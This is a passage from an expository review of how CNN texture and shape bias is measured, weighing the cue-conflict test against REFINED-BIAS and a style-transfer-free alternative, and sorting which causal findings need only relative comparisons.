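A weakness of REFINED-BIAS as independent evidence is that Kim and colleagues judged it partly by whether it showed the effects they expected, such as more shape preference after training on repainted photographs. They also chose classes with distinctive cues. When they used classes with less distinctive cues, none of the four kinds of training they expected to favour shape had a significant effect, while adversarial training did. They argue that such classes give unreliable measurements, but the result means the effects may not hold for ImageNet as a whole.

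### The case for keeping the cue-conflict test

Defenders of the cue-conflict test can reply that REFINED-BIAS uses white contours on a black background, which look very unlike training photographs. The same problem led Geirhos and colleagues to move on from silhouettes and edge drawings. Kim and colleagues reduced it by choosing recognisable classes, but CNNs still named only 46% of the shapes correctly. A low shape score on REFINED-BIAS could therefore reflect unfamiliarity with drawings, little use of shape, or both.

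All four original networks had classified the source pictures correctly, so the conflict doesn't depend entirely on unidentifiable textures either. People gave almost the same answers when Geirhos and colleagues told them to go by shape as they did under neutral instructions, which suggests that people use shape by default in this task.

The best support comes from Heinert and colleagues, who expected a test without style transfer to be an improvement and found that it ranked models in much the same way. Their shape bias first divides a network's accuracy on each version of the pictures by the average for all 43 models:

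shape bias = (S / s) / (S / s + T / t)

Here S and T are the network's accuracies on the shape and texture versions, and s and t are the averages. The rank correlation with the cue-conflict score was 0.905, and it was 0.925 for accuracy on the shape versions alone. A model's cue-conflict score is therefore a good indicator of how well it recognises objects without their surface detail.

This support has limits. Heinert and colleagues compared several methods and chose the irregular cells partly because they gave the best agreement with the old score. With square patches, the correlation was only 0.268, and with diamonds it was negative. Their 43 models also range from VGG-19 to models trained on image-text pairs, so the two scores could agree across that range and still disagree about two ResNet-50s with slightly different training.

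Their formula cannot show whether networks prefer texture in an absolute sense either, because 50% is roughly the score of an average model in the group. ConvNeXt, for example, scores 56% with this formula and 35% on the cue-conflict test. ResNet-101 scores 36% and 18%, so it is on the texture side of 50% on both.

### Which causal findings depend on the absolute score

Many findings about the causes of texture bias require only a comparison of two networks on the same images. Even if the images exaggerate texture for both networks, a higher shape match in one can still be informative. The comparison fails when a change in training affects how a network handles the peculiarities of the images, as may have happened with adversarial training. Blurring the test images also raises the score without changing what a network has learned.

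Claims that a network crosses 50%, or that it closes a certain fraction of the gap to people, require the two cues to be equally clear in the images and as clear to people as to networks.

| Finding | What it needs | Evidence from other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Repainted training photographs increase the use of shape | A difference | Supported by REFINED-BIAS |
| Colour distortion, blur and noise increase it | A difference | Related augmentations had the same effect on REFINED-BIAS |
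| Random crops reduce it | A difference | No matched comparison of crops |
| With the same augmentation, SimCLR does not beat training on labels | A difference | No matched comparison of objectives |
| AlexNet uses shape more than VGG-16 | A difference | Reversed on REFINED-BIAS |
| Standard ImageNet training makes CNNs rely mostly on texture | The absolute score | Conflicting |
| Combined augmentations make a ResNet-50 prefer shape | The absolute score | Not tested |
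| Most of the gap to people comes from something other than crops | The absolute score for people and networks | Not tested |

The criticism of ratios applies less to the finding about random crops than to many others, because shape match rose in all four networks when Hermann and colleagues switched to centre crops. The size of the effect remains uncertain, and the sceptics' results may include some of it, because Burgert and colleagues trained their basic ResNet-50 on crops covering at least 30% of the photograph, instead of the usual minimum of 8%. This should have made it somewhat less dependent on texture than the standard version.

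Measuring small differences reliably takes repeated training runs, whichever test is used. In *BiasBed*, Kalischek, Caye Daudt and colleagues (2022) trained ten networks with each of several methods. Accuracy on texture-bias test sets, including the cue-conflict images, varied widely between runs and even between successive passes of the same run. The 3-point gaps between convolution and local attention, and between SimCLR and its matched label-trained network, could therefore easily reverse in another run.

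The method sceptics designed to challenge the original claim also provides evidence about causes, without using cue-conflict images. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch on five sets of satellite and aerial photographs and five sets of medical images. Weakening texture reduced the performance of networks trained on satellite and aerial images much more than that of networks trained on everyday photographs, while the medical networks depended more on colour. The datasets differ in size and number of classes as well as in content, but the architecture was the same throughout, so how much a CNN depends on texture varies with its training data.
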